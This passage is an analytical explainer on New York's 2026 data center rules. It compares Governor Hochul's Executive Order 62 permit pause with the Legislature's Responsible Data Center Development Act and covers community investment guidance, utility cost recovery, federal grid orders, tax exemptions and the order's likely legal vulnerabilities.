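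The PSC has also set special electricity rates for much smaller computing sites. In 2018 it let municipal utilities in upstate New York charge more to customers who used over 300 kilowatts in a small space, mainly cryptocurrency miners. A developer therefore cannot assume that staying under 50 MW will keep a site out of a new rate class.

### What the Legislature passed

The Responsible Data Center Development Act passed both houses on June 4, 2026, three days after Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the Senate version. Assemblymember Didi Barrett sponsored the Assembly version, which the Senate substituted for its own before the vote. Best Law Firms reports votes of 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* reports a Senate vote of 43–17.

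Advocates had wanted a three-year ban. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the bill "more of an omnibus bill" that combined several others, according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

The text in New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) defines a data center as a computing site with a peak demand of at least 1 MW. Its duties increase with size:

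- From 1 MW, a data center must meet energy efficiency goals that the state will set.
- From 5 MW, it must also buy renewable power, and its builders must follow labor rules.
- From 20 MW, it is a "large data center", and the moratorium, hearings, separate utility rates and payments to the host community apply as well.

For one year after the bill takes effect, its moratorium would bar DEC from giving a large data center any new permit, registration or other approval. The order lets a 100 MW site go ahead if it needs only registrations and general permits. The bill would stop nearly every such site, because backup generators usually need enough diesel to require a fuel tank registration.

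The moratorium exempts renewals and modifications of existing approvals, as well as large data centers that start construction by the effective date. It does not exempt complete applications. A developer could try to start building before Hochul signs, but SEQRA's regulations forbid physical work on a site until the environmental review is finished.

The bill bars DEC from issuing approvals during the year but not from reviewing applications, so DEC could have a decision ready when the moratorium ends.

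After the moratorium, DEC could issue an approval only if the developer had held a public hearing in a host community at least three months earlier. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the project's energy use, water use and tax breaks. A developer could avoid a delay by holding the hearing during the moratorium.

The bill would give DEC 18 months to produce an environmental report on data centers statewide, with at least 120 days for public comment and hearings in five regions. The report would cover electronic waste, farmland and public subsidies, among other subjects. Because the bill's moratorium would last only 12 months, DEC could be issuing permits again six months before the report is due. Executive Order 62 avoids this by tying the end of its pause to the study. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who supports the bill, praised that feature of the order in *Data Center Moratorium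 Executive Order Response*.

Electric, gas and water utilities would each have to put large data centers in a separate rate class by June 1, 2030, and charge that class the full cost of serving it. The state could also require financial guarantees such as letters of credit, which would help cover the cost of a substation if a developer cancelled after the utility had built it.

Large data centers would also have to cover any rise in energy prices that they cause. Suppose their demand raised the wholesale price by $2 per megawatt-hour, and New Yorkers used 150 million megawatt-hours that year. The data centers would owe:

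$2 × 150,000,000 = $300 million.

The price increase is invented, and the real one would be hard to calculate.

The bill would require a data center of 5 MW or more to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. Nuclear power would not count, because the state's definition of renewable energy leaves it out. The bill does not require the renewable plants to be new, so a contract with an existing dam could count.

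The data center would also have to generate as much renewable power on site as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible", which would usually be a small share. A 35 MW site running at full load would need 102,200 megawatt-hours a year to meet the one-third requirement. Generating that much on site would take about 78 MW of solar panels, assuming they average 15% of their maximum output, and the panels would cover several hundred acres.

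**Labor and host communities.** The bill would require builders of data centers of 5 MW or more to pay prevailing wages, the local rates that the state sets for public works, unless they had a project-wide agreement with the building trades unions. They would also have to use apprentices and American iron and steel. Developers of new large data centers would pay for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for local residents, community infrastructure, and measures to protect local water. The PSC would set the amounts.

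### Existing data centers

The order's pause applies only to construction and expansion, but several of the bill's requirements would apply to data centers already operating. The renewable power rules cover "every data center" of 5 MW or more, and the new rate classes make no exception for existing customers. Burns also reports that the bill could affect sites with water-intensive cooling. One likely reason is that, under the bill's separate water rates, those sites would pay the full cost of supplying their water.

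The efficiency goals would apply to the most sites. The bill applies them to all data centers, which it defines as starting at 1 MW, though Gonzalez's announcement, New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), gives the threshold as 5 MW. Existing operators would have two years to comply, but the bill does not specify when that period begins and sets no specific penalty for missing the goals.

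### The order and the bill compared

| Point | The order | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 MW or more that the site uses or could use | Peak demand of 20 MW or more |
| Buildings counted together | On the same site or sites that touch | On the same site, under common ownership or control |
| What stops | DEC's processing of discretionary permits | DEC's issuing of any new approval, including registrations |
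| Projects that can go ahead | Those with applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Those under construction by the effective date |
| Exempt uses | Mainly manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Manufacturing, and research sites that a public research institution controls |
| When it ends | When DPS submits the study and findings | After one year |
| Statewide study | By DPS, with no deadline | By DEC, within 18 months |
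| Electricity costs | DPS considers ways to recover them | Separate rate class by June 1, 2030 |
| Renewable power | No required share | One-third from 2030, rising to 90% from 2040 |
| Construction labor | No wage rule | Prevailing wages, apprentices and American steel |
| Host communities | State guidance on bargaining with developers | Programs that developers must fund |
| Who can change it | The governor alone | The Legislature and the governor |

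The order and the bill have different exemptions. The order does not cover a hospital group's 25 MW data center, because of both its size and its use, but the bill has no medical exemption. A private university's research center might not qualify for the bill's exemption either. The bill also lists "data processing services" among the uses it covers, so a large cryptocurrency mine would find it much harder to argue that it is not a data center.

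### Three projects under both sets of rules

Suppose Hochul signs the bill unchanged on December 15, 2026. Each of the following projects is new, has no exemption and still needs a DEC wetland permit. None has started construction, and DEC had not found any of their applications complete by July 14, 2026.

Neither the order nor the bill's moratorium stops a 15 MW project. Under the bill, the project would still have to follow the labor rules, meet the efficiency goals and, starting in 2030, buy a third of its electricity from renewable sources. If the owner later added 6 MW, the site would reach 21 MW and count as a large data center, with separate utility rates and a public hearing before any new DEC approval.

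The order does not stop the 35-megawatt project, but under the bill DEC could not issue its wetland permit until December 15, 2027. The developer could use the year to finish the local review and hold the required hearing. Getting the wetland permit before Hochul signs the bill might not be enough, because the site would probably still need a fuel tank registration, which DEC could not issue during the moratorium.

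A 60-megawatt project has to wait for both the order's pause and the bill's moratorium to end. If the statewide study finishes in May 2027, the bill would hold up the permit for about seven more months. If the study takes until April 2028, the order would hold up the permit for more than four months after the bill's moratorium ended.

If DEC had found the 60 MW project's application complete in June 2026, the order would let DEC issue the permit. But if DEC had not issued it by December 15, the bill would block the permit for a year.

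### Why Hochul used an order

Hochul's office said it used an order because the bill was complex and the state needed to act quickly. The complexity is easy to believe, since the bill amends five bodies of state law and leaves gaps such as the unclear deadline for the efficiency goals. The need for speed is a weaker reason on its own, because the bill also takes effect immediately on signing, so an order was faster only because Hochul wanted changes to the bill first.

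Politics probably mattered too. Shortly before the bill passed, Hochul said municipalities should decide on data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* reported that Democrats felt they needed to address voters' concerns before the November election. The order let Hochul act before the election without committing the state to permanent rules on power, wages and rates.

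These reasons explain why she chose an order, but not why she set the threshold at 50 MW instead of 20.

### The case for each threshold

Kelles argues that data centers below 50 MW "can still have significant economic and environmental impacts". A 20 MW site at full load would use 175,200 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 26,000 average New York households. Its noise and generator exhaust could also be a serious problem for neighbors. Gonzalez argues more broadly that large technology companies have written their own rules for too long.

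Cuddy & Feder's *The State Legislature’s Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development* objects that the bill would regulate much more than the hyperscale and AI sites in the news. The firm wrote this before the order, so it was not comparing the two thresholds. The objection is strongest for the bill's lowest tier. At 3,000 square feet per megawatt, a 1 MW data center could be the size of a large house, and its owner might be a local company with no connection to AI.

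The State Reliability Council's list gives a rough count of projects between the two thresholds. Of its 53 requests, 46 are for 50 MW or more, so at most seven are for 20 to 50 MW, and some of those may not be data centers. The seven would add less than 350 MW, or about 2.5% of the total. The 28 data centers that Gonzalez counted in NYISO's queue average nearly 350 MW each. The actual number of projects between the thresholds could be higher, because many sites of that size connect at lower voltages and never enter NYISO's queue.

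Lowering the threshold to 20 MW would therefore make little difference to the statewide grid now. It would do more for neighbors of mid-sized sites and make the pause harder to avoid. A developer can cut a 60 MW project to 49 MW and keep most of its business, but would lose two-thirds of that business by cutting the project to 19 MW.

### Where the bill stands

Supporters kept pressing Hochul for the bill after she signed the order. Legislators toured possible data center sites in August, and Gonzalez was still campaigning for it in November, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026). Clark's *Full list* (2026) reported that Hochul finished acting on a batch of 61 other bills on November 23, vetoing 21 of them. The data center bill was still on its way to her on December 2, when Dalban photographed Gonzalez at a rally for it.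 Two days later Earthjustice said Hochul had indicated she would sign.

Hochul normally has 10 days to act once the Legislature delivers the bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. A decision is therefore likely by the end of December, but it could come later because the state constitution gives the governor 30 days for bills that arrive after the Legislature has adjourned for good. For example, Hochul vetoed a wrongful-death bill from the 2022 session on January 30, 2023.

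She could also sign the bill in exchange for a chapter amendment, a deal in which lawmakers agree to pass specific changes the following year. Clark counted at least five such deals in the November batch, and Greenberg Traurig reports that Gonzalez expected amendments to this bill. An amendment could change the threshold, the length of the moratorium and the rules for existing sites. Until lawmakers passed it, the original text would be law, so a 35 MW project could be stopped in December and allowed to proceed a few months later.

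If Hochul vetoes the bill, the Legislature could override her with the votes of 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, two-thirds of each house. The bill got more votes than that in both houses in June. But the Legislature very rarely overrides a veto, and lawmakers would have to return to do so before the two-year session ends on December 31. After that, supporters would have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

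## What else the order tells state agencies to do

The order also gives the agencies work on local benefits, grid costs, connection rules and water. None of it determines when the pause ends, but it could change what a large data center pays to connect and what it owes its host town. ISOC LIVE's account of the order separates what an agency must do from what it must only consider:

| Task | Agency | Must do or consider? | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
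|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the Community Investment Framework | ESD | Must do | September 12, 2026 | Published September 15 |
| Form a working group on connecting data centers | DPS | Must do | September 12, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Report on how transmission owners study large loads | DPS | Must do | October 12, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Protect customers from stranded costs, perhaps through a Grid Acceleration Fund | DPS | Consider | No date | No final rules reported |
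| Report on water withdrawal rules | DEC | Must do | July 14, 2027 | Not yet due |

An agency that must only consider an idea can reject it and still comply with the order.

### The Community Investment Framework

The framework is ESD's guidance for towns, counties and other local bodies negotiating with a data center developer. ESD released an outline on the day of the signing, took comments until August 13 and published the final document on Tuesday, September 15, according to the Reuters report *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* (Ward, 2026). The deadline was three days earlier, on a Saturday.

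Its main recommendation is that a community ask for at least $1 million in local investment for each megawatt of the project's demand. The target would be $50 million for a 50 MW data center and $500 million for the 500 MW project at STAMP, about 2.6% of the STAMP project's reported cost. *New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt* (2026) explains that the figure is a starting point for negotiation, not a tax or a state fee.

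Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) calls these amounts significantly higher than those in typical host community agreements. The town of Byron, also in Genesee County, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years for a 280 MW solar project, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*. That is about $89,000 per megawatt, less than a tenth of the new benchmark. But a megawatt of servers costs far more to build than a megawatt of solar panels, so data center developers can probably afford to pay more.

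At $1 million per megawatt, NYISO's highest forecast for 2040, about 2,880 MW, would bring towns statewide less than $3 billion, even if all of it were data centers and every town got the full amount. Morales (2026), in *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*, reports that towns could receive more than $9 billion, which would take more than 9,000 MW of new data centers.

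The benchmark counts "utility demand", which leaves room for argument about sites with their own power plants. If a 300 MW data center generated 200 MW on site and took 100 MW from the grid, its developer could offer $100 million instead of $300 million. Neighbors could reasonably object to the lower offer, since an on-site gas plant adds noise and pollution.

The money could go into a locally run fund for roads, sewers, housing, child care, schools or job training. The framework also suggests terms that cost the developer less:

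- limits on noise and light, landscaping, and other "Good Neighbor Commitments";
- prevailing wages, local hiring and apprenticeships;
- yearly public reports on jobs, energy and water use, and payments into the fund;
- further commitments if the data center expands.

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. The framework advises officials to examine these requests closely and to withhold only trade secrets and similar business information that the state's Freedom of Information Law already exempts. A town that followed this advice could still tell residents how much water and power a project would use. Morales adds that the guidance tells towns to plan for maintenance costs and for a developer possibly abandoning the site.

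### What a town can do with it

The framework does not change a town's powers, and its benchmark of $1 million per megawatt is only advice. A town can refuse a project that offers that amount, approve one that offers nothing, or use the benchmark for a 35 MW project that the pause does not cover.

A town has the most bargaining power before it grants a rezoning or special permit. Industrial development agencies, the local bodies that grant tax breaks to businesses, can also use the framework and make a tax break depend on the developer's promises.

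Turning the benchmark into a compulsory fee would be risky. In *Albany Area Builders Association v. Town of Guilderland* (1989), New York's highest court struck down a town's road-improvement fee on new development because state law already governed how towns pay for roads. Under US Supreme Court rulings, any payment that a government demands for a land-use permit must also relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. A fee for a sewer that the data center will use would meet that test more easily than a fee for child care. A voluntary agreement with the developer avoids most of these problems.

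Towns need to consider how to enforce a developer's promises as carefully as the amount promised. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, describes best practices in this field as "nascent", so towns have few examples to copy. A promise of $50 million over 20 years is worth little if the company closes in year three. A town can ask for money at fixed construction stages, a guarantee from the parent company, or the right to recover tax breaks if the developer breaks its promises.

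Critics also worry about what the payments are for. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany asked for measures that reduce a data center's harm to the whole community, not "goodies to buy off individual residents" (*Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Yvonne Taylor of Seneca Lake Guardian, which opposes large data centers, objects to the approach itself. She said "a bigger check from a developer" would not make such a facility a good neighbor (*Seneca Lake Guardian pushes back on Hochul’s plans for large data centers*, 2026).

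The framework is advisory, but in a December 4 op-ed Hochul proposed requiring developers to hold a public hearing and sign a binding community benefits agreement before they receive state environmental permits. Although the $1 million figure would still be voluntary, every developer who needed such a permit would have to reach some agreement. That would greatly strengthen a small town's bargaining position. It could also let a town veto a project that met every environmental standard, unless the rule specified what happens if talks fail.

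### Who pays when a data center shrinks or leaves

New York's regulators follow a "beneficiary pays" principle, under which a new customer covers the cost of grid upgrades that directly benefit it. According to the New York Public Service Commission's February order, state rules already require customers to pay for installing new facilities, including upgrades identified during the connection process. But the principle does not prevent stranded costs if the utility pays for the upgrades first and relies on the customer's later bills to recover the money.

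Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation and power line for a data center that plans to use 200 MW. It charges the data center $25,000 a year for each megawatt used, which would repay the $100 million in 20 years, ignoring interest and the utility's profit.

The table shows how much of the $100 million other customers would have to cover under three payment arrangements. The "80% minimum" contract requires the data center to pay for at least 160 MW in each of the 20 years, even if it uses less or closes.

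| What the data center does | Pays only for what it uses | 80% minimum | Pays everything upfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 200 MW for 20 years | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Uses 100 MW for 20 years | $50 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Leaves after five years | $75 million | $15 million | $0 |
| Cancels after the utility has built | $100 million | $20 million | $0 |

If the utility had a million other customers, a $75 million shortfall would cost them $75 each. The shortfall would be smaller if another business moved in and used the substation.

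A minimum payment protects other customers only while the data center's owner can pay. Developers often create a separate company for each project, and that company may own little besides the project. The utility would therefore need a guarantee from the parent company or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not.

Making developers pay upfront is safer for other customers but can be unfair to the first developer, since later projects may use the same substation. The PSC has dealt with this problem for small power producers by requiring each project that benefits from an upgrade to share the cost. It could do the same for data centers.

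"Beneficiary pays" is harder to apply to power supply than to wires and substations. A utility can identify the customer who needs a new substation, but if a data center's demand raises the market price of electricity, everyone who buys power pays more. The order directs DPS to address both kinds of cost.

### The Grid Acceleration Fund

The order requires DPS to consider ways to protect customers from these costs, including a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. According to ISOC LIVE, such a fund might require data centers to:

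- pay upfront toward grid improvements;
- cut their power use when the grid is short, in what utilities call demand response;
- help pay for new clean power;
- contribute to an insurance pool.

The insurance pool would cover costs that a failed project could not. If 20 developers each needed a $100 million upgrade and paid 5% of its cost into the pool, it would hold $100 million, enough to cover one complete failure. But a fall in demand for AI computing might lead several developers to cancel in the same year, and the pool could pay for only one of them. Individual guarantees would probably need to cover most of the risk, with the pool as a backup.

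DPS may also evaluate requiring data centers to pay for new clean power plants or batteries dedicated to their own use. The governor's July 14 press release, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, also describes the fund as something for DPS to consider. A developer therefore cannot yet calculate what it would owe. *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026) reported on October 7 that the governor's announcement gave no final rates, payment formulas or starting dates. In the December op-ed, Hochul again proposed that developers pay for grid upgrades, and added that they should pay for home energy-efficiency improvements.

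### The large-load proceeding

The PSC would probably develop the fund in its large-load proceeding, Case 26-E-0045. Barclay Damon's *New York Public Service Commission Commences Proceeding to Address Interconnection Reforms* (2026), a law firm alert from February 13, reports that the proceeding opened on February 12. Thompson Hine writes that the order directs DPS to start a proceeding within 60 days, but this one was already five months old when the order was issued. Thompson Hine may have confused the proceeding with the working group, which does have a 60-day deadline.

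The PSC set six aims for the proceeding:

- modernize how buildings connect to the grid;
- make upgrades and their costs easier to predict;
- make data centers pay the costs they impose on the electric system;
- keep the system reliable;
- take account of the state's climate law;
- look for ways that new large loads could lower everyone's rates.

The last aim sounds unlikely, but it can work because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in grid costs and delivers 10 million megawatt-hours, so it charges an average of $100 for each. A new data center uses 1 million megawatt-hours and adds $50 million in costs. If it pays the same rate as everyone else, the average falls:

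$1,050 million ÷ 11 million = about $95 per megawatt-hour.

If the data center added $150 million in costs instead, the average would rise to about $105. The average would also reach $105 if the utility spent the $50 million and the data center never opened. Whether large loads help or hurt other customers therefore depends on the cost of serving them and on whether they come online.

For data centers, the PSC said it may consider long-term contracts, special charges, on-site generation or storage, and agreements to cut power use when the grid is strained. It also told DPS staff to look for ways to use waste heat, such as warming nearby buildings. The staff's white paper, due in February, should show which of these ideas they recommend.

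Earthjustice warns that Hochul's plan to make large data centers supply their own power or pay a premium could lead to many new gas plants. In a report it produced with the Better Data Center Project, it expects gas to provide about 80% of the energy from such projects over the next five years. Earthjustice wants the state to require new renewable power that matches a data center's full demand from its first day. That would reduce emissions more than the Legislature's one-third requirement but would be much harder for a developer to meet.

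### The working group and the transmission owners' report

DPS had to form a Data Center Interconnection Working Group by September 12 to identify and resolve problems in connecting large customers. It also had to bring together the utilities and public authorities that own the high-voltage lines and review how they study the effects of large loads.

Sources differ on the 90-day report. ISOC LIVE describes it as a DPS report to the PSC on the transmission owners' methods, while Thompson Hine describes it as recommendations from the working group. ISOC LIVE follows the order section by section, so its version is more likely to be right. The report was due on October 12, counting 90 days from the signing. A developer can check the docket for Case 26-E-0045 to see whether DPS filed it.

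The methods matter because a poor study can miss a cost that emerges only after a project is approved. Suppose a line has 250 MW to spare and two developers each ask for 200 MW. Each project fits when studied alone, but together they exceed the spare capacity by 150 MW, and someone has to pay for a bigger line. If one of the requests is speculative, however, a study that counts both could lead the utility to build a line nobody needs.

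For some large projects, the transmission owner's study is the only one. For example, the pause covers a 60 MW data center, but NYISO does not study one that connects below 115 kilovolts.

### The parallel federal order

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, is pressing NYISO on similar questions. On June 18, 2026, nearly a month before Hochul acted, it issued "show cause" orders requiring each regional grid operator it regulates to explain why its existing rules are still just and reasonable or propose changes. *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order* (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026), a presentation by two NYISO managers, summarizes the order for New York.

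FERC shares Hochul's concern about stranded costs. NYISO's rules have no standard agreement to prevent them, so FERC suggested one that commits the customer to a minimum contribution, much like the 80% contract above. A developer can pay for the equipment at its own site without covering wider network costs, which weakens NYISO's assurance that developers generally pay for upgrades.

FERC also wants non-refundable application fees and, as a project's study advances, stricter proof that the project is ready. Developers might have to disclose duplicate requests for the same project. Such rules could shrink New York's queue and make it clearer how much demand is real.

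FERC's definition of a large load also starts at 50 MW, but it covers factories as well as data centers, applies only to connections above 69 kilovolts, and puts loads that share a connection with a power plant in a separate category. A 60 MW data center on a lower-voltage line could therefore be subject to the pause without meeting the federal definition.

In July, NYISO proposed to screen each large load for 90 days and then study its effect on the grid for another 90. A data center that could reduce its power use on command might connect before the necessary upgrades were finished if it let NYISO cut its supply when the wholesale price rose above $200 per megawatt-hour. Loads of 10 to 50 MW would go through a simpler process run by the transmission owner. NYISO was also considering whether to treat nearby loads in this range as one large load if they totaled at least 50 MW.

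NYISO's response to FERC was due on August 17, or around November 16 if FERC granted the longest extension. Its final proposal may differ from the July ideas.

FERC's order is meant to connect large loads faster, while the state's pause delays their permits. The two do not directly conflict, because the federal order concerns the grid and does not require DEC to issue anything.

### Sales tax exemptions

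Hochul also promised on July 14 to seek the repeal of sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. The repeal is not part of the order, because a governor cannot repeal a tax law alone. *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers* (French, 2026) describes her as the latest of several state leaders to focus on these incentives.

The exemptions are valuable because servers are expensive and wear out quickly. The state's 4% sales tax on $1 billion of equipment would come to $40 million, and local sales tax could add about as much again. An operator that replaced its servers every five years would save that amount each time.

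Some data centers can get a tax exemption directly under state law, while others get one through an industrial development agency, often along with a property tax cut. Reinvent Albany's *Subsidy Sheet* reported that Stream sought $472 million in tax breaks for a Genesee County data center with 122 jobs, or $3.9 million per job. The $472 million comes from an earlier application, but it is close to the $500 million the framework would recommend for the current project. A town that negotiates a large payment should therefore check how much tax revenue it, the county and the schools are giving up.

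Hochul's December plan would end the state exemptions and limit the tax breaks that industrial development agencies can offer. It would tie local incentives for new construction to union labor agreements. It would also bar hyperscale data centers from buying discounted hydropower from the New York Power Authority, the state-owned electricity producer.

The repeal was still a proposal on December 4, so the existing exemptions remain available. The Legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027, and developers planning to buy equipment after that cannot count on the exemptions, especially if the pause delays their purchases.

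## Whether the order would stand up in court

News reports through early December 2026 mention no lawsuit against the order. The law firm Thompson Hine knew of none in July but thought legal challenges were likely, while another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, was unsure whether anyone would sue. No court has ruled on the order, so the likely answers below are inferences from New York statutes and court decisions in other disputes.

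| Question | Likely answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May a governor pause permits without a new statute? | Probably, while applications are incomplete | Court decisions on earlier executive orders |
| May DEC ignore its deadlines? | Probably not, once an application has everything the law requires | Wording of the statute |
| Did the pause need formal rulemaking? | Not for the governor, but possibly for DEC | Statute and court decisions on agency policies |
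| Does money already spent protect a developer? | Not without a permit | Established court test |
| Is the July 14 cutoff unlawfully unequal? | Probably not | Established court test |

Davis Wright Tremaine raises all of these questions except the one about deadlines, but does not answer them. Developers' best argument may be the one based on the deadlines.

A developer would normally sue through an Article 78 proceeding, New York's procedure for challenging state agencies. A developer who won would usually get only a decision from DEC, which could still refuse the permit. A lawsuit might also take as long as the pause, which may explain why nobody appears to have filed one.

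Article 78 claims must generally be filed within four months. The deadline for challenging the order itself was probably in mid-November 2026. A developer whose application DEC later puts on hold could argue that the four months start when DEC refuses to process it.

### The governor's authority

New York's constitution gives lawmaking power to the Legislature and executive power to the governor. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, has applied that division to several executive orders.

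In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), the court struck down Governor Hugh Carey's order requiring many state employees to file detailed financial statements. It also barred them from taking outside jobs without permission and from holding political party office. Chief Judge Breitel wrote that a governor has only the powers that the constitution and statutes grant. Governors have wide latitude in how they enforce a statute but cannot go beyond its policy. They have less latitude where the Legislature could feasibly set precise standards itself.

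In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), Chief Judge Wachtler upheld an order from Governor Mario Cuomo that had state agencies hand out voter registration forms. He wrote that a governor violates the separation of powers only by acting "inconsistently with the Legislature" or usurping its role. The Election Law already called for the broadest possible participation, and the election boards were cooperating. The court barred agencies from providing locked boxes for completed forms, so a court can block part of a program and leave the rest in place.

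In *Bourquin v. Cuomo* (1995), Chief Judge Kaye upheld an order creating a private board to represent household utility customers. The order did not tell the board which policies to pursue, and Kaye contrasted it with detailed rules that the court had struck down, such as a smoking code and an affirmative action program for city contractors.

The statewide study and the working group seem likely to survive a challenge under these decisions. SEQRA already provides for generic studies, and the working group resembles the task force in *Clark*. Breitel cautioned that a governor who can oversee a state body cannot always direct it. That could matter for the PSC, whose commissioners serve fixed terms, but the PSC has cooperated by starting the review.

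The pause is harder to defend because it affects private applicants directly. The state would argue that DEC already has discretion over these permits and that the Legislature wants agencies to study environmental effects before they act. On this view, Hochul is only telling a department how to schedule its work. The pause does not deny any application or change the standards for a permit.

A challenger would argue that the order sets a megawatt threshold, a list of exempt uses and a cutoff date, which are the kind of details found in a statute. DEC's permit laws address effects such as emissions and damage to wetlands, not whether a building holds servers. In 2022, New York used a statute to pause air permits for power plants that supply cryptocurrency mining.

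### What the Legislature's bill changes

The Legislature had considered but not passed proposals similar to the orders in *Clark* and *Bourquin*. In both cases the court refused to treat this as disapproval, since a legislature can have many reasons for not acting. Judge Jasen, dissenting in *Clark*, argued that a governor needs specific authority from the Legislature and cannot adopt a program it has repeatedly rejected.

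This time both houses passed a bill, but it is unsigned and has no legal force, so the order cannot violate it. The vote suggests that most lawmakers do not object to a pause as such. Assemblymember Kelles, who supports the bill, called the order "a step in the right direction".

A challenger could still use the bill as evidence that a pause requires legislation. Best Law Firms notes that the bill would add a new article to the Environmental Conservation Law, which may mean lawmakers thought DEC needed new authority. That is weak evidence, because legislatures often require agencies to do things they could already do.

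The differences between the order and the bill are a bigger problem for Hochul. Lawmakers chose a 20 MW threshold, a one-year limit and protection for projects under construction, and Hochul chose none of these. Cuddy & Feder's *New York’s First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* says the order "obviates the need" to sign the bill. A challenger could argue from this that Hochul replaced the Legislature's policy with her own. Breitel wrote in *Rapp* that a governor has no power to make a law even when it is impossible to get one passed.

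Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that lawyers compare the order to Hochul's 2024 changes to congestion pricing, the toll for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. Carter Ledyard & Milburn makes the same comparison and notes that she cut the planned toll from $15 to $9. The comparison is a poor guide to whether the order is legal, because the Legislature had authorized the toll in 2019, while the data center bill is not yet law. Hochul's earlier suspension of the toll also led to lawsuits, which a state judge refused to dismiss in September 2024.

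A closer precedent is Governor David Paterson's December 2010 order, which kept high-volume hydraulic fracturing on hold until DEC finished its environmental study. Paterson signed the order instead of a bill suspending certain gas drilling permits, which he vetoed. The trustee of a bankrupt drilling company and a landowners' group later sued over the delay. A judge dismissed their cases in 2014 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue, so the court never decided whether the state could make applicants wait.

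In July, Hodgson Russ expected Hochul to veto the data center bill by the end of the year, but Dalban reported that the bill was still on its way to her on December 2. If she signs it, her authority to issue the order will matter less for a year, because the statute will block most of the same permits. A veto would leave the order as the only statewide pause and strengthen the argument that she had substituted her own policy for the Legislature's.

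The decisions probably favor Hochul as long as DEC is holding applications that are incomplete anyway. They favor her less if DEC holds an application that meets every legal requirement, because the order would then conflict with a statute.

### The conflict with DEC's deadlines

The pause mostly avoids conflict with DEC's deadlines for deciding applications, which start only when an application is complete. A conflict arises if a developer submits everything the law requires and DEC does not respond. The application then becomes complete by default, usually after 15 days, which starts the deadlines.

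Suppose a developer files such an application on January 4, 2027. The project is a major one under DEC's rules, its own SEQRA review is finished, and it needs no hearing. DEC follows the order and does nothing:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 19 | The application becomes complete by default |
| April 19 | DEC's 90 days to decide run out |
| April 21 | DEC receives the developer's certified letter about the missed deadline |
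| April 28 | Five working days have passed, and the law treats the permit as granted on standard terms |

The developer would have a permit about a month before the earliest likely end of the pause. The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, has an exception to these automatic approvals, so a developer needs to check that the permit qualifies. DEC's regulations also require the letter to identify the application and state that the applicant is seeking a decision under this provision, and an incorrectly addressed letter has no effect.

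DEC could prevent the automatic approval by refusing the permit within the five days. But the order directs DEC to leave applications undecided, and DEC would need a reason for refusal that fits the permit's own standards. A governor's wish for more time probably would not qualify.

Courts do not always penalize an agency for missing a deadline. In *Matter of Dickinson v Daines*, a 2009 Medicaid case, a New York appeals court held that the state health department could still act after a 90-day limit had passed. That limit came from a regulation, and the court found no sign that the Legislature had meant to end the department's power to act. DEC's deadlines are in a statute that specifies what happens when DEC is late, so the decision does little to help DEC.

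A governor can suspend a statute for up to 30 days at a time during a declared disaster emergency. The accounts of Executive Order 62 mention no such declaration. Without one, the order cannot override the deadlines.

The state's best answer is SEQRA, which bars an agency from approving an action before its environmental review is finished. In *Sun-Beach Real Estate Development Corp. v. Anderson*, a state appeals court held in 1983 that the time limit for approving a subdivision did not start running until the developer had submitted a draft impact statement. New York's highest court affirmed the decision the following year.

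But *Sun-Beach* concerned a project's own review. In the example above, the project's own review is finished, so DEC would have to argue that SEQRA also requires it to wait for the statewide study. Part 617 has no express rule that stops all projects of one type while an agency studies that type.

The 24 groups say on readMedia that the statewide study's draft scope focuses mainly on grid connections. If so, the study gives DEC little reason to delay a wetland permit. A study that clearly covered the effects of the data centers themselves would strengthen DEC's argument and answer the groups' complaints.

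SEQRA probably protects DEC in most cases, because few large data centers will have finished their own environmental reviews before the pause ends. A developer is most likely to win if it has a modest project on an old industrial site and a town has already found that the project would cause no significant environmental harm.

### Whether the pause needed formal rulemaking

Under the State Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. The act's definition of "agency" excludes the governor, so Hochul did not have to follow this process before signing the order.

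DEC does have to follow it when making rules. In a 1985 case about the state health department, the Court of Appeals described a rule as a fixed, general principle that an agency applies without regard to other relevant facts. DEC's practice of holding every incomplete application from a covered data center seems to fit that description, because DEC does not consider how much harm each project would do.

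The court applied similar reasoning in *Schwartzfigure v. Hartnett* (1994). The state labor department had recovered overpaid unemployment benefits by automatically withholding half of a person's later payments. The court held that this blanket policy was a rule, which the department should have adopted through the formal process.

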